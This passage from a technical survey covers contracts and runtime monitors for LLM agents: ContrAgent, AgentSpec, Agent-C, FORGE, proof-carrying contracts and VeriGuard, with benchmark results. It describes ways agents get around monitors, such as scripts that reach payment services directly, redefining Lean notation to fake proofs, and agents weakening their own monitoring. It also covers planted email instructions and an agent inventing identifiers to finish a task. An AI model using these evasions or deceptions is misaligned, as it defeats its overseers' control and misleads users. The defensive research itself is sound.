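A contract that specifies only the outcome omits even more. In *BABA-Bench*, 254 of the 921 runs with the right outcome broke at least one procedural rule. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of the cases it completed. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), about 27% of GPT-5's successes involved a procedural violation or a failure in dealing with the user, compared with 76–78% for a Mistral model. The ranking of some models reversed when such runs no longer counted. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found procedural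 violations in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect outcome scores.

Agreement between two agents is also poor evidence that their contract determines the result. As *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) points out, they may agree because they share a default. A replacement model with a different default may then break a system that relied on the unwritten one. For ordinary code, *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) judges equivalence only relative to a stated range of inputs, set of observable behaviours and set of assumptions about the environment.

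Leoveanu-Condrei's claim holds for any conclusion that follows from the contract alone, such as a system property derived by composition. Anything else the system depends on has to go into the contract.

### A contract for a summariser

Suppose an agent receives a question from a user, along with the names of some documents, and writes a summary that answers the question. It has one tool for reading a document and another for delivering a message. In plain words, it assumes:

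- A1. The request names one to three documents of at most 5,000 words each. (Program)
- A2. The user has permission to read them. (Program)
- A3. The reading tool returns the complete current text or an error within a minute. (Program, if the document store publishes version numbers and lengths)
- A4. The request is of a kind that the developers have tested. (No agreed test)
- A5. No document contains hostile instructions. (Judge)

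It guarantees:

- G1. It reads only the named documents and sends messages only to the user who asked. (Program)
- G2. It delivers exactly one message, within ten minutes and after trying to read every document. The message is a summary if it could read them all, and otherwise a notice listing those it couldn't read. (Program)
- G3. A summary has at most 200 words. (Program)
- G4. The run uses at most 60,000 tokens. (Program, after each model call)
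- G5. The documents support every sentence of a summary. (Judge)
- G6. A summary tells the user what the user wanted to know. (No agreed test)

Let u be the user, q the question, D the set of named documents, τ the trace and m the message. Let F be the set of documents whose last reading returned an error.

A1: 1 ≤ |D| ≤ 3, and words(d) ≤ 5,000 for all d ∈ D

A2: may_read(u, d) for all d ∈ D

A3: every call read(d) returns text(d) or error within 60 s

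A4: (q, D) ∈ T, where T is the tested domain

A5: not hostile(d), for all d ∈ D

G1: every tool call in τ is read(d) with d ∈ D, or deliver(m, u)

G2: τ contains exactly one deliver(m, u), at a time t ≤ 600 s and after read(d) has returned for all d ∈ D; if F ≠ ∅, then m = notice(F), and otherwise m is a summary

G3: if F = ∅, then words(m) ≤ 200

G4: tokens(τ) ≤ 60,000

G5: if F = ∅, then supported(s, D) for every sentence s of m

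G6: if F = ∅, then answers(m, q, u)

With each label read as a set of behaviours, the contract is the pair (A1 ∩ … ∩ A5, G1 ∩ … ∩ G6).

The clauses depend on each other. Without the length limit in A1, no fixed budget in G4 would be enough. Three documents of 5,000 words come to roughly 20,000 tokens, but an agent that fetches them one at a time usually resends the earlier ones to the model at each step, which brings the total to about 40,000.

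The notation can also mislead. The condition words(m) ≤ 200 has an exact meaning, but "hostile", "supported", "answers" and T are only names until someone supplies a judge or a definition. An empty summary satisfies G1 to G5, since it contains no unsupported sentence. Only G6 rules it out, and G6 has no agreed test.

A single pair also means that if one document contains hostile instructions, A5 fails and the agent no longer has to meet any of its guarantees, including the one about who receives its messages. It's better to write two contracts, as the engineers did for the control unit and its monitoring unit. The first assumes only A1 to A3 and guarantees G1 to G4. The second assumes A1 to A5 and guarantees G5 and G6. The first contract still applies when a document contains instructions to write to a stranger. A model with only its prompt may then violate it, but a program that blocks delivery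 to anyone except u can enforce the clause about recipients.

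## Keeping the contract with a monitor outside the model

Some researchers want a program to enforce most clauses of a contract, as it can with the summariser's clause about recipients. They argue that nobody needs to trust the model, because it can act on the world only through tool calls, and an ordinary program can inspect each call before it runs. The program can then enforce the clauses it checks even if the model misreads its instructions or follows someone else's.

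Computer security has long used such programs, called reference monitors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes moving enforcement from the model to a deterministic reference monitor, one that always gives the same verdict on the same trace. Such a monitor can give strong guarantees, but only if the policy it enforces is correct.

### How ContrAgent checks a call

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues presented in September 2026, follows assume-guarantee theory more closely than other monitors. Its contracts consist of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that a program can evaluate without calling a model. Some test for a fact, such as Call(refund), which holds if the agent calls the refund tool, and Perm(Q), which holds if the caller has permission Q. Others compare a number with a limit. Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 tests the size of a refund, and Cnt(refund) ≤ 1 tests the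 number of refunds so far, which the monitor counts itself.

Each predicate describes either the agent's own tool calls or its environment, which includes tool results, user messages, permissions and other agents' actions. A guarantee may use both kinds, but an assumption may use only environment predicates, so an agent can't escape its guarantee just by making a call that falsifies the assumption.

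The operators of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, connect the predicates. G p means that p holds at every step, F p means that p holds now or at some later step, and X p means that p holds at the agent's next action. The formula p U q means that q eventually holds and that p holds at every step until then.

A standard procedure turns any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one event at a time and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Each contract has one automaton for its assumption and one for its guarantee. ContrAgent stores the part of each formula that the trace has yet to satisfy, rather than building the full automata. It updates this part after every event, so checks don't slow down as the run gets longer. With 38 to 65 contracts loaded, the median check took about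 a tenth of a millisecond on a laptop.

After each event, a contract has one of three verdicts:

- ACTIVE: the trace has not permanently broken the assumption or the guarantee, though the agent may still owe an action.
- FAIL: the trace has broken the guarantee beyond repair, and the assumption could still hold.
- IDLE: the trace has broken the assumption beyond repair, so the agent owes nothing under this contract.

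The monitor checks each proposed call against the contracts before the tool runs. If the call would permanently break a guarantee, the monitor blocks it and removes it from the trace. It then tells the model which contract the call would have violated and, where possible, what to do first. An operator can also have the monitor substitute a safer call or ask a person.

The same contracts can score a finished run, but the result may differ from a live monitor's. Suppose the agent breaks its guarantee at step 5 and the environment breaks the assumption at step 9. A live monitor blocks step 5. A program that scores the finished trace returns IDLE and doesn't count the agent's breach, because the final verdict uses plain implication. Abadi and Lamport's stricter reading, which requires the guarantee to hold one step longer than the assumption, would still count it.

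### A refund of fifty dollars

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the method with a contract that has no assumption. It guarantees that an approval occurs, that no refund comes before it, and that no refund exceeds $42. In the notation above, this is

(¬Call(refund) U Call(approve)) ∧ G(Call(refund) → Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42)

The automaton needs three states, called "waiting", "approved" and "failed", and starts in "waiting". If the agent looks up the order, neither Call(refund) nor Call(approve) holds, so the call runs and the state stays the same. A refund of any amount at this point would lead to "failed", and the monitor would block it.

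Next, the agent obtains the approval. Call(approve) holds, and the automaton moves to "approved". The agent then proposes a refund of $50. Call(refund) holds, but Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 is false, so the call would lead to "failed". No later event could repair this, so the verdict is FAIL, and the monitor blocks the call before any money moves. The monitor also removes the call from the trace, so the automaton is still in "approved". If the agent now proposes $42, the refund goes through.

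The monitor won't catch errors that the contract doesn't rule out. Two refunds of $42 both pass, unless the author adds Cnt(refund) ≤ 1. A refund to the wrong account also passes, because this contract doesn't use ContrAgent's predicate for matching accounts. The contract is also too strict. The operator U requires the approval to occur, so a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours ends in FAIL. Adding the alternative "or no refund ever occurs" fixes this, and Xiao and colleagues use that form in another example.

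People can write the formulas by hand or have a language model draft them from a policy document. If a model drafts them, a program links the draft to the fixed list of predicates, and the system translates each formula back into English for a person to review. ContrAgent also tests each contract for consistency and compatibility, and searches for groups of contracts that can't all hold at the same time. These tests wouldn't reveal the missing limit on the number of refunds, because the contract is consistent without it.

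### The SOPBench experiment

The main evidence for ContrAgent comes from SOPBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures. It covers customer service for banks, vehicle licensing, healthcare, hotels, libraries, universities and online shops. Each task has a starting database, a procedure with conditions and numerical limits, and a label indicating whether the procedure permits the customer's request.

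Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks from each domain with gemini-2.5-flash, a fast Google model from 2025. They compared the unguarded agent with one that had the procedure in its prompt, one with a second model judging its calls, and one under ContrAgent's contracts. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not happen. The figures are averages over the domains and three trials.

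| Condition | Success on permitted tasks | Safety on forbidden tasks | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 91% | 32% | 1.96 s |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s more |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s more |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s more |

In the hotel domain, the unguarded agent completed every task, whether permitted or forbidden. With the procedure in its prompt, it refused nearly all the forbidden requests but completed only 30% of the permitted ones. Under the contracts, it completed all the permitted tasks and carried out none of the forbidden ones.

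The advantage over prompting depends on the procedure's length. With ten or more conditions, the prompted agent completed 18% of the permitted tasks, and the agent under contracts completed all of them. With one or two conditions, the prompted agent completed 87% and the agent under contracts completed 78%, and both avoided every forbidden action. A designer with a short procedure may therefore gain little from a monitor, at least with this model.

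With a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%. Safety under the contracts stayed at 98%, as one would expect if the guarantee comes from the monitor. Success under the contracts fell from 90% to 68%, so it depended on the model.

Three features of the experiment favour the contracts. Xiao and colleagues compiled them from the benchmark's own procedures, which were already structured, so the monitor enforced nearly the same rules that determined the correct outcomes. The result therefore shows that a program can enforce a good policy, but is weaker evidence that people can write one. On recorded runs from other models, the same contract library missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs. Success and safety were also measured on different tasks, so the table doesn't show how often an agent completed a task without breaking a rule. Xiao and Liu,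 two of the paper's three authors, work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent derives from that company's open-source software.

### Three other monitors

ContrAgent's predecessors differ mainly in what their rules can express and when they check them.

A rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) names an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's main example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a fixed action, or have the model examine its own plan. This last response leaves the decision to the model, so a rule that relies on it guarantees nothing. In a test with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, and the robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

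Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), mainly enforces rules about the order of tool calls, such as "before reading an order, the agent must have identified the customer who owns it". The rules can also query the tools' databases. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the shop's policy in its prompt but still tried to make the refund. Agent-C looked up the original payment method and blocked the refund.

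For each proposed call, Agent-C checks whether the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules. It does this with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If the model's weights are available, Agent-C runs the check during text generation and can discard a forbidden call and have the model continue from an earlier point. With commercial models, it has to prompt again from the start.

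FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reads a supplier's document and a confidential file, then tries to email someone outside the company. Each action is harmless on its own, but FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both an untrusted document and a secret. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logical query language for databases, and can trace influence through any number of steps and between agents. Xiao and colleagues point out that these rules can require an earlier event but not a later one.

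| System | What its rules can express | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A condition on an event and the run so far, with a choice of responses | Before an action, after its result and at the end of the task |
| Agent-C | The order of calls, later obligations and facts in the tools' databases | While the model writes a call or just afterwards, before the call runs |
| FORGE | The influence of earlier events on a call, across several agents | Before a call runs |
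| ContrAgent | Order, counts and later obligations, with assumptions separate from guarantees | Before a call runs, when its result arrives and at the end of the session |

### Whose guarantee it is

For a language model M, nobody knows how to establish directly that M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, as implementing a contract requires. But let K be the set of traces that the monitor allows. If K ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, then

M ∩ K ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

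for every M, because M ∩ K is never larger than K. Only K needs a proof, and K is the behaviour of a short program.

This shows that the agent and the monitor together meet the guarantee, but not whether the agent would meet it alone. A company can replace the model and keep the guarantee, but the guarantee no longer holds if the company moves the model to a harness without the monitor, as with Ahn and Kim's briefing agent.

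The formula also holds if the monitor blocks every call, because no forbidden call runs and the system keeps every safety clause. Such a monitor would score 100% for safety on SOPBench and 0% for success. Both it and a useful monitor would satisfy a contract made up only of safety clauses.

Liveness clauses can state the missing requirement, but the monitor can't enforce them. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a contract requires a confirmation message after every refund. After a refund, the contract stays ACTIVE while the message is outstanding. If the agent tries to end the session without sending it, ContrAgent reminds the agent, and if the agent ignores the reminder, the verdict becomes FAIL. By then, the customer has already received the refund without a confirmation. A stricter contract can require the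 confirmation as the very next action. ContrAgent then rejects all other calls, but the agent may still never send the message.

A monitor that can act on its own has more options. It could use AgentSpec's fixed actions to send a standard confirmation, which works whenever a program can supply the missing step. In the summariser's contract, a program can stop a second message or one longer than 200 words. If the agent never writes a summary, the program can send an apology, but the user still has no summary.

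### The verifier tax

How much a monitor reduces an agent's useful work has to be measured, and one study's results seem discouraging. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report that a verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and without a violation. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, call this the most consequential empirical finding among them. They attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes, but caution that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

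On SOPBench, by contrast, the contracts left success almost unchanged. The original study's design accounts for much of the disagreement.

Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. They compared an agent working alone with two versions in which a planner proposed each step and a verifier reviewed each action. In one of these, the verifier's prompt contained explicit policy rules. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the third ran anyway.

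| Model and domain | Completed: alone | Completed: policy verifier | Completed safely: alone | Completed safely: policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agents hardly ever completed a task safely even without a verifier, so blocking can't explain why safe completion was rare. Adding a verifier barely changed total completion either. The measurable drawback was extra computation, since the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. A program that checks a call in a fraction of a millisecond avoids most of this computation, though the agent still has to try again after a block.

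It is still puzzling that a verifier could intercept 94% of violations and leave almost no safe completions. The 94% counts individual proposals by GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. With the policy verifier, 20.9% of this model's 345 shop runs, or about 72, reached the goal with at least one violation. The rule that let a proposal through after three rejections can explain at most one of these runs, because it was triggered in only 28 runs in the whole study and only one of those succeeded. So the verifier must have approved the violation in nearly all of the 72 runs.

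The verifier's instructions may explain this. Almost all of this model's violations in the shop were invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give any personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated database accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The study's audit counts this as a violation, but the verifier's prompt required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. The verifier could therefore follow its instructions and still let the most common violation pass. Sah and colleagues recommend a deterministic program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result.

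The two experiments thus differ in at least four ways:

- ContrAgent's monitor is a program, and the verifier was a language model. SOPBench also included a model as judge, and with it the agent completed only 24% of the permitted tasks.
- The contracts on SOPBench closely matched the benchmark's rules, whereas the τ-bench verifier had instructions that conflicted with the audit.
- Without a guard, the agent on SOPBench completed 91% of the permitted tasks. The agents on τ-bench completed between 5% and 29% of all tasks.
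- Sah and colleagues required correctness and compliance on the same task, and the SOPBench figures do not.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but Agent-C's evaluation comes close. Kamath and colleagues used the same two τ-bench domains and counted a task as complete only if the agent also followed the policy. With Qwen3-8B, a model about as small as GLM-4-9B, Agent-C raised the completion rate from 11% to 42% on the shop tasks and from 12% to 39% on the airline tasks. AgentSpec's rules gave 29% and 27%, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call, gave 7% and 17%. The type of monitor therefore seems to matter a lot, and a small model can complete many more tasks while following the policy when a program guides it.

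The comparison isn't exact. Agent-C enforces the same rules that Kamath and colleagues use to measure compliance, so its perfect compliance score is expected. Their rule for reading an order requires a successful customer search and a match between that customer and the order. An agent that guessed the right customer would pass, but Sah and colleagues would count the guess as a violation.

Blocking an action can increase the number of completed tasks when the action was a mistake and the error message helps the agent correct it. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. The gains came from the tasks in which FORGE blocked something, where success rose by 31.1 percentage points for the airline and 8.3 for the shop.

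Other policies had the opposite effect. On AgentDojo, a set of office tasks that tests resistance to planted instructions, an agent without FORGE completed 83.7% of the tasks when no attack was present. It completed 62.5% under a policy that traced where the details of each action came from, and 33.2% under a stricter policy that forbids consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. Under the stricter policy, an agent that has to read an email and then act on it may have no permitted way to finish. How much a monitor reduces task completion therefore depends on whether the policy leaves a permitted way to finish the task and whether the agent can find it.

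### What a monitor depends on

All of these guarantees assume that the agent can't get around the monitor or alter it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from FORGE's guarantee any policy that lets an agent change the policy itself or the monitor's process. A policy that lets an agent edit any file on the machine where the monitor's rules are stored could fall under this exclusion.

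The guarantee also has two conditions. Every relevant action must pass through the monitor before it takes effect, and the facts the monitor relies on must be accurate. The first condition can fail without any tampering. If an agent may run its own programs, it can write a script that contacts the payment service directly. A monitor that checks for calls to the refund tool then detects only a call to run a script. FORGE covers requests made through the usual web libraries, but not lower-level network connections.

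One remedy is to keep the payment service's password out of the agent's reach. FORGE can add such credentials to a request after approving it, so a request from a script that bypasses the monitor lacks them. In Weng and colleagues' terms, this makes a code-checked rule close to a capability-bound one.

The second condition is that the monitor has an accurate view of events. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report each call and result correctly, and its counts will be wrong if a report is missing. Some facts are uncertain even when they are reported correctly. One of FORGE's airline rules depends on the customer's reason for cancelling, which the system extracts from the conversation. If the customer lied, the program still applies the rule correctly, but the airline may pay a refund it doesn't owe.

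The policy must also be right, because a monitor can't detect violations of a rule that nobody wrote. Language models can help draft policies, with mixed results. In Kamath and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop policy into rules that gave the same compliance and completion rates as the hand-written ones. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household robot, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. On another benchmark, cited by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations from English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

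## Requiring a proof for each action

Whoever writes a monitor's rules has to work out in advance which tool calls could do harm. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes an alternative called PC2, in which the parties to a contract state only what must stay true, such as "spending never exceeds 2,000 euros", and describe what each tool can do. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call satisfies the contract. A program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. On this view, a learned component can meet a much richer contract than a finite automaton can track, without anyone proving anything about the component itself.

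### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from research on operating systems. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how a kernel, the core of an operating system, could safely run a program from an untrusted source. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) demonstrates the method on a short assembly-language function that sums a list of integers. A routine computes a logical formula, the verification condition, from the function's instructions, precondition and postcondition. If the formula is provable, the function reads only the memory that the policy allows, and its postcondition holds if it finishes. The supplier and the recipient both compute the formula. The supplier then proves it, and the recipient only checks the proof. If someone tampers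 with the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the resulting program is also safe.

Once a program has passed its check, it can run any number of times without another, because its text is fixed. An agent has no fixed text, since it chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require a new proof for every call.

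### From the contract to the tool call

Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, and the agency may prefer hotels that pay it a commission. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every instant:

- Commitments, including fees, come to at most 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
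- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The goal is a visa and a confirmed booking for each night. The agency receives 300 euros when its agent proves it has reached the goal. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

The agent runs inside the Airlock, a program that holds the money and the passport. The contract's tools are the agent's only way to affect the outside world, and the Airlock controls them.

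Let s be the state, which includes the amount committed, the bookings and the ratings, and let C(s) mean that s satisfies all the clauses. Each tool T has a model D(i, s, s′), which holds if the state s′ could occur at some point during a call with input i that starts in s. The model has to cover half-finished operations, errors and changes that other people make during the call. It may include states that never occur, but it must not omit any that do.

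The Airlock derives the statement that the agent must prove, called the obligation, from the clauses and the models. The agent may see only part of the state, so the obligation covers every compliant state that would look the same to the agent. For each such s, it requires

∃s′ D(i, s, s′) and ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

The second condition means that no possible effect of the call breaks a clause. The first condition excludes calls that the model doesn't cover, which would otherwise satisfy the second vacuously.

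The agent submits the call together with a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock runs the call with the same input and records the new state. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can correct the proof or choose another action.

The world may change while the agent prepares a proof. Meanwhile, the Airlock repeatedly performs a control step, in which it reads the state and then waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. The proof must allow for a stated number of these steps, after which it expires.

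Control steps can also prevent overruns in the middle of an operation, which Ye and Tan's token budgets could not do. Suppose an agent has 100 euros for cloud computing, its jobs cost up to 6 euros an hour, and stopping them takes up to half an hour, which can add 3 euros to the bill. The contract can require that the bill plus 3 euros never exceeds 100. If control waits an hour at a time, it may wait another hour only if the bill is at most 91 euros, because an hour of work and a shutdown could add 9. At 92 euros it stops the jobs, and the final bill is at most 95.

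Settlement is also a tool call, and its precondition is the goal, that the trip is arranged. The agency can't collect the 300 euros until its agent proves this, and the family can't withhold the money afterwards.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that tries to cheat. It attempts to book the Hotel Belvedere for the commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the obligation is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. In both rejections, the Airlock finds only that the agent hasn't proved what it had to prove, without detecting the commission or recognising the email as an attack.

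### A booking of 1,100 euros

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros to the first night. Its next call books a room at a price of at most q euros. The Airlock adds q to the recorded commitments before it sends the payment instruction, so during the call the total is either 900 or 900 + q. The budget clause therefore requires

900 + q ≤ 2,000

If the cap q is 1,100, the total can reach exactly 2,000, and Lean's automatic arithmetic can prove the inequality. If q is 1,101, the total can reach 2,001, so the obligation is false and a sound checker will reject any proof the agent submits. The call fails even if the room would have cost only 950 euros, because the model allows any charge up to the cap. The agent can lower the cap and try again.

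A fixed limit of 600 euros a night would also protect the budget, but it would rule out one night at 900 and two at 500, which come to only 1,900. PC2 allows this choice although nobody planned for it. An ordinary monitor that adds up the payments would allow it too, without a proof. The proof becomes useful when no simple test can decide whether a call is safe. For example, an agent might submit a program to run under a clause that forbids programs from ever writing outside a certain folder. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, but an agent may be able to prove it for the one it wrote.

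The obligation requires each action to preserve the clauses, but it doesn't require progress towards the goal. The booking at 1,100 euros leaves every clause true but uses up the budget after two nights. The agent can no longer pay for the third, so the goal is probably out of reach.

### Why the agent's intentions don't matter

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Showing that 8,633 is not prime requires a search for its factors, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a formal proof records every step, so the checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules of the logic. The agent can use any other program to help find the proof, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on its source.

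This division also makes the gate as permissive as a safe gate can be. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any safe rule based on the same view and models admits only calls whose obligations hold. If no algorithm can decide the obligations, every safe automatic rule must reject at least one call whose obligation holds.

The Airlock has to write the obligation itself, because an agent that could write it might redefine a symbol so that the statement meant only "true", then prove that. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case where agents exploited notation changes this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, a script that compares submitted Lean files with their specifications, guards against related tricks such as adding an axiom.

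The main theorem is proved in the same way as for circular safety contracts, by showing that there can be no first violation. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. Control steps preserve them, which the contract's designers must prove before the start. Each tool call preserves them because the checker has accepted a proof that it does. The agent only supplies requests and proofs, and a false statement has no valid proof, so the theorem holds whether the agent is honest, hostile or obeying a planted instruction. As with a monitor, though, the guarantee applies only to the agent and the Airlock together.

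### What the theorems assume

The theorems rest on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs |
| Coverage | The tool models include every state that can occur during a call |
| Control | The control step starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant |
| Execution | The Airlock runs only the calls whose proofs it has accepted, one at a time, and keeps its readings current |
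| Fidelity | The recorded state remains a true description of the world |
| Adequacy | If a true description satisfies the clauses, the world is safe in the sense the parties specified |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock |

If the first four conditions hold, the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, including during a call. With fidelity and adequacy, the specified safety property also holds in the world. With isolation, a tool's effects don't depend on which agent is present, so the designers can justify coverage and fidelity once for all agents.

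Another theorem concerns how a contract in the standard form ends. The contract may never start, because its starting conditions don't hold. It may settle, in which case the goal was true when settlement began. Or the control step may terminate it after finding a stated condition, such as an approaching deadline. If a contract with a deadline starts, it begins settling or terminating by that deadline. Nothing guarantees that the agent will arrange the trip or that a bank will complete a transfer.

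Designers can reuse part of this work. They can establish coverage and fidelity for a payment tool and a booking tool separately, then combine the results if neither tool causes changes that the other's model excludes. This is close to Jones's rule for combining rely and guarantee conditions. But the theorems cover only one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources, and subcontracts between agents, to a second paper.

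The definitions and proofs are also written in Lean 4, so a computer has checked that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. It can't check that a particular bank or hotel satisfies those assumptions.

### From compliance to safety in the world

The clauses apply to the Airlock's records, and records can be wrong. The ledger might show commitments of 2,000 euros when the provider has charged 2,050. Let w be the state of the world, and let ρ(w, s) mean that s describes w correctly. Fidelity requires every operation to preserve ρ. Adequacy requires

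ρ(w, s) and C(s) → Safe(w)

For the budget, let a be the amount charged, b the total in the ledger and B the limit of 2,000 euros. Only the Airlock can issue payment instructions, and it records the maximum amount of each one before sending it. The provider never charges more than that maximum, so a ≤ b. The clause gives b ≤ B, and therefore a ≤ B. If the Airlock waited for the receipt before recording a payment, a could exceed b in the meantime.

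A programmer can prove that the Airlock records each instruction first, but only the provider can ensure that the provider's charge stays within the maximum. If the provider may exceed the maximum by ten euros, the Airlock must record 1,110 euros for a booking capped at 1,100, and that booking no longer fits the budget.

If the hotel cancels a booking after confirming it, the statement "the hotel confirmed the room" stays true, but "the hotel is holding the room" becomes false. If the family's goal requires the second statement to be true, the contract depends on the hotel to honour its confirmations, and the agent's proof can't establish that it will.

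Isolation is equally important. Suppose the agent also knows the family's credit card number and pays a hotel directly, which takes the total over budget. If the ledger doesn't change, it no longer describes the world, so fidelity fails. If the ledger does change, the new state breaks the clause. Coverage then fails if the tool model omitted that state. If the model included it, the agent can't prove the obligation, because the overspending could happen during any call. If the agent can always pay this way, the system can no longer authorise any call.

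The usual way to isolate an agent is to run it in a sandbox with no network access, except perhaps to the company that hosts its model. That exception matters for clauses like the passport one, because an outside company hosting the model receives what the agent sees, even if every tool call carries a proof. The travel contract avoids this problem for the passport by hiding its contents from the agent.

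The hotel ratings come from an "expert", a procedure that the parties fix in advance, such as a particular language model with a particular prompt. The contract treats the expert's recorded answer as true. The agent can therefore prove that a hotel has a recorded rating of 8, but not that the hotel is good. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model. Recording the first answer stops the agent from asking again until it gets the answer it wants, but it also preserves a mistaken answer unless the contract allows a review.

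The same technique could apply to the summariser's guarantee that the documents support every sentence. A proof would then show that the appointed judge had approved each sentence, but it would not change the judge's error rate.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties list all such conditions before signing and record who is responsible for each one. The payment provider could be responsible for the spending limits, for example, and the Airlock's operator for isolation. They add that a promise to take responsibility for a failure is no substitute for evidence that the condition holds. Assumptions about payment limits and network access are still easier to investigate than assumptions about what a language model will do. The proofs don't establish whether the clauses express what the parties want.

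### What has been tried

Ciliberto and colleagues report no trial with real agents. The travel session is an illustration, and its proofs are only sketches. It is therefore unknown how often agents would find proofs before they expire, how much useful work they would complete, and what resources that would take. They write that an evaluation should report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls.

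Indirect evidence suggests that finding proofs may not be the main obstacle. The travel contract mostly needs simple arithmetic and checks on short lists, and current models can do far more than that. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, describes them as "quite adept" at proving theorems in Lean. In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype closer to Necula's original scheme, coding agents write programs with proofs that the Verus verifier checks.

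Describing the tools and the contract correctly is probably harder than producing the proofs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They write for a company that sells formal verification, but their point applies directly to PC2, where a wrong tool model leads to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

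### Verifying the policy once

Another option is to prove the monitor's policy correct in advance and then run it like any other program. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a plain-language request into a Python policy function with a precondition and a postcondition. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a program verifier, which tries to prove the Hoare triple. If a test or the proof fails, the model revises the policy. During the agent's run, the finished function determines whether each action may proceed.

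Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents with planted instructions, corrupted memories and hidden triggers. Without a defence, between 49.9% and 63.7% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and with VeriGuard none did. The agent completed fewer tasks under attack with VeriGuard than it did when there was no attack. Its completion rate fell from 76.5% to 67.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 99.8% to 85.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.

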